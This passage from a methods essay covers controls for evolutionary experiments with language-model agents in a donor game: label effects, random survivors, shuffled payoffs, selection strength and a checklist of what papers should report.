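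*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) found that a label can influence a model even when the content stays the same. Models answered yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, then read a two-sentence argument for the opposite answer. When the argument was labelled as coming from a specialist instead of an unnamed assistant, three models changed their answers 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more often. Four newer models did so 2.0 points more often on average.

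In a separate test without arguments, adding a good track record to the specialist's description made all five models change their answers more often, although the increase was significant for only two. Adding that the specialist might be wrong reduced Claude Sonnet 4's changes from 7.8 to 1.4 per cent.

The figures come from questions with evidence at hand, so they don't measure how much a "best-performing" label would change a donor-game strategy. But even a small effect could accumulate over nine handovers.

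The order of the advice may matter too. *Promptbreeder* (2023) describes a system that evolves prompts to help models answer questions. One of its methods lists existing prompts from worst to best and asks a model to write another. Because the model tended to imitate the last prompt on the list, the researchers told it that the list ran from best to worst. This false description seemed to make the new prompts more varied. An experimenter who studies labels should therefore put the advice in random order.

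To separate the label from selection, the experiment needs four versions. The figures below are invented, and show the average donation in generation 10 for populations that started at 50 per cent:

| | Advice labelled "best-performing" | Advice without a performance label |
|---|---|---|
| Top six survive | 70% | 62% |
| Random six survive | 66% | 60% |

The usual design would show only the rise to 70 per cent, and selection would seem to have added all 20 points. The other versions show that donations rise by 10 points with neither selection nor the label, through rewriting, adaptation during play or both. Adding the label while still choosing survivors at random raises donations by another 6 points, and selection adds only 4 more. Without the label, selection adds 2 points.

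The control should treat the scores the same way as the label. If newcomers in the control see the true scores of six random survivors, the model can favour the advice of the highest scorers, which reintroduces selection. The program should therefore attach the scores of the actual top six to the random survivors' advice, in random order. In the versions without a label, it should leave the scores out.

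Agents should also get the same information about survival in all four versions. The original instructions include a statement that the best half will survive, which would be false in two of the versions. Leaving it out of all four is simpler, unless its effect is part of the study.

If average donations vary between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 10-point difference between two versions takes about 36 runs of each. At 2024 prices, the 144 runs needed for four versions would have cost about $1,470 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $13 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Testing whether the label's effect is 10 points larger with selection than without it would take twice as many runs.

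### Shuffled payoffs

Another way to remove selection is to let the agents play as usual, then shuffle their scores before applying the selection rule. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a similar control for a simulated ecology. Alongside the real populations, the program keeps a shadow set in which changes in population size are assigned to random species. Populations of up to about 50 individuals per species were common even without selection, whereas earlier studies had used a threshold of ten to identify species that had adapted successfully.

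Under truncation, shuffling the scores is equivalent to choosing survivors at random, since only rank matters. Under a Moran process, shuffling preserves the unequal chances of reproducing, which setting the selection strength to zero would remove. If one score is very high, a randomly chosen agent receives it and is much more likely to reproduce than the others. Drift in the control is therefore closer to drift in the real run than it would be with zero selection strength.

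The control doesn't match the real run perfectly, because inherited success can let a few families take over faster in the real run. So if the real run loses more diversity than the control, that is a sign of inherited success, but it doesn't show that cooperation caused that success.

### Changing the strength and form of selection

If selection causes a rise in cooperation, making selection stronger or weaker should change the rise. The Fermi rule suits this test because β doesn't affect the expected number of copies. For any two agents, the chance that the first copies the second and the chance that the second copies the first add up to 1, so on average half of all comparisons lead to copying. A run at β = 0 is therefore a neutral control with the same expected turnover.

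Reasonable values of β would be 0, 0.25, 1 and 4, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If cooperation rises equally at β = 0 and β = 4, selection is unlikely to be the cause. If cooperation barely changes at β = 0 and rises more at each higher value, selection is the most likely explanation.

The effect does not always grow steadily as β increases. In the 512-agent study by Willis and colleagues, the Collective share in one game fell and then rose again. Reporting results across the whole range of β is therefore better than reporting only those at the lowest and highest values. The run at β = 0 is essential when a language model rewrites free text, because nobody can calculate the neutral level in advance.

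Repeating the simulation with a second selection rule tests whether the result depends on the form of selection. Truncation that keeps half of 12 agents replaces six, and the Fermi rule with one comparison per agent also makes six copies on average, so the two are easy to compare. Newcomers should read the same number of parents' strategies under both rules. In the donor game, newcomers read six under truncation, while an agent under the Fermi rule copies one, so the experimenter would have to give each newcomer only one parent under truncation.

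If cooperation beats the neutral control under both rules, selection for high payoffs is a plausible cause. If cooperation beats it only under truncation, the cause may be specific to ranking, such as an advantage for strategies with unusually variable scores.

### What a paper should report

A missing item in this list doesn't make a result wrong, but it leaves a particular doubt that readers can't resolve for themselves.

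| A paper should report | Warning sign if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Who leaves, who becomes a parent and how many agents change per generation | Readers cannot estimate how fast drift acts, or whether harming rivals pays |
| How payoffs become fitness, with β and typical payoff gaps | Selection may have been almost absent or almost deterministic |
| Population size, number of generations and number of independent runs | A lucky family may have produced the trend |
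| Results of every run, with the number of statistical tests | The featured run may be the most favourable one |
| The starting strategies and mix of types | The final result may mostly reflect how the population began |
| The model version, sampling temperature and full rewriting prompt | Nobody can check the direction of the mutation bias |
| The scores, labels and order of advice that newcomers see | The wording may have steered the new strategies |
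| What agents know about selection | A response to the announcement may look like evolution |
| A neutral control with the same turnover and prompts | Rewriting alone may explain the change |
| Traits of survivors, removed agents and newcomers in each generation | Readers cannot separate selection from transmission |
| How parents and offspring behave with the same fixed partners | Successful strategies may not be inherited, or may only appear to change |
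| Cooperative actions as well as labels | A "selfish" type that often cooperates may be misread |
| Traits that the game does not reward | Cooperation may have risen as a side effect |
| Results for other values of β and a second selection rule | The finding may hold only for one setting |
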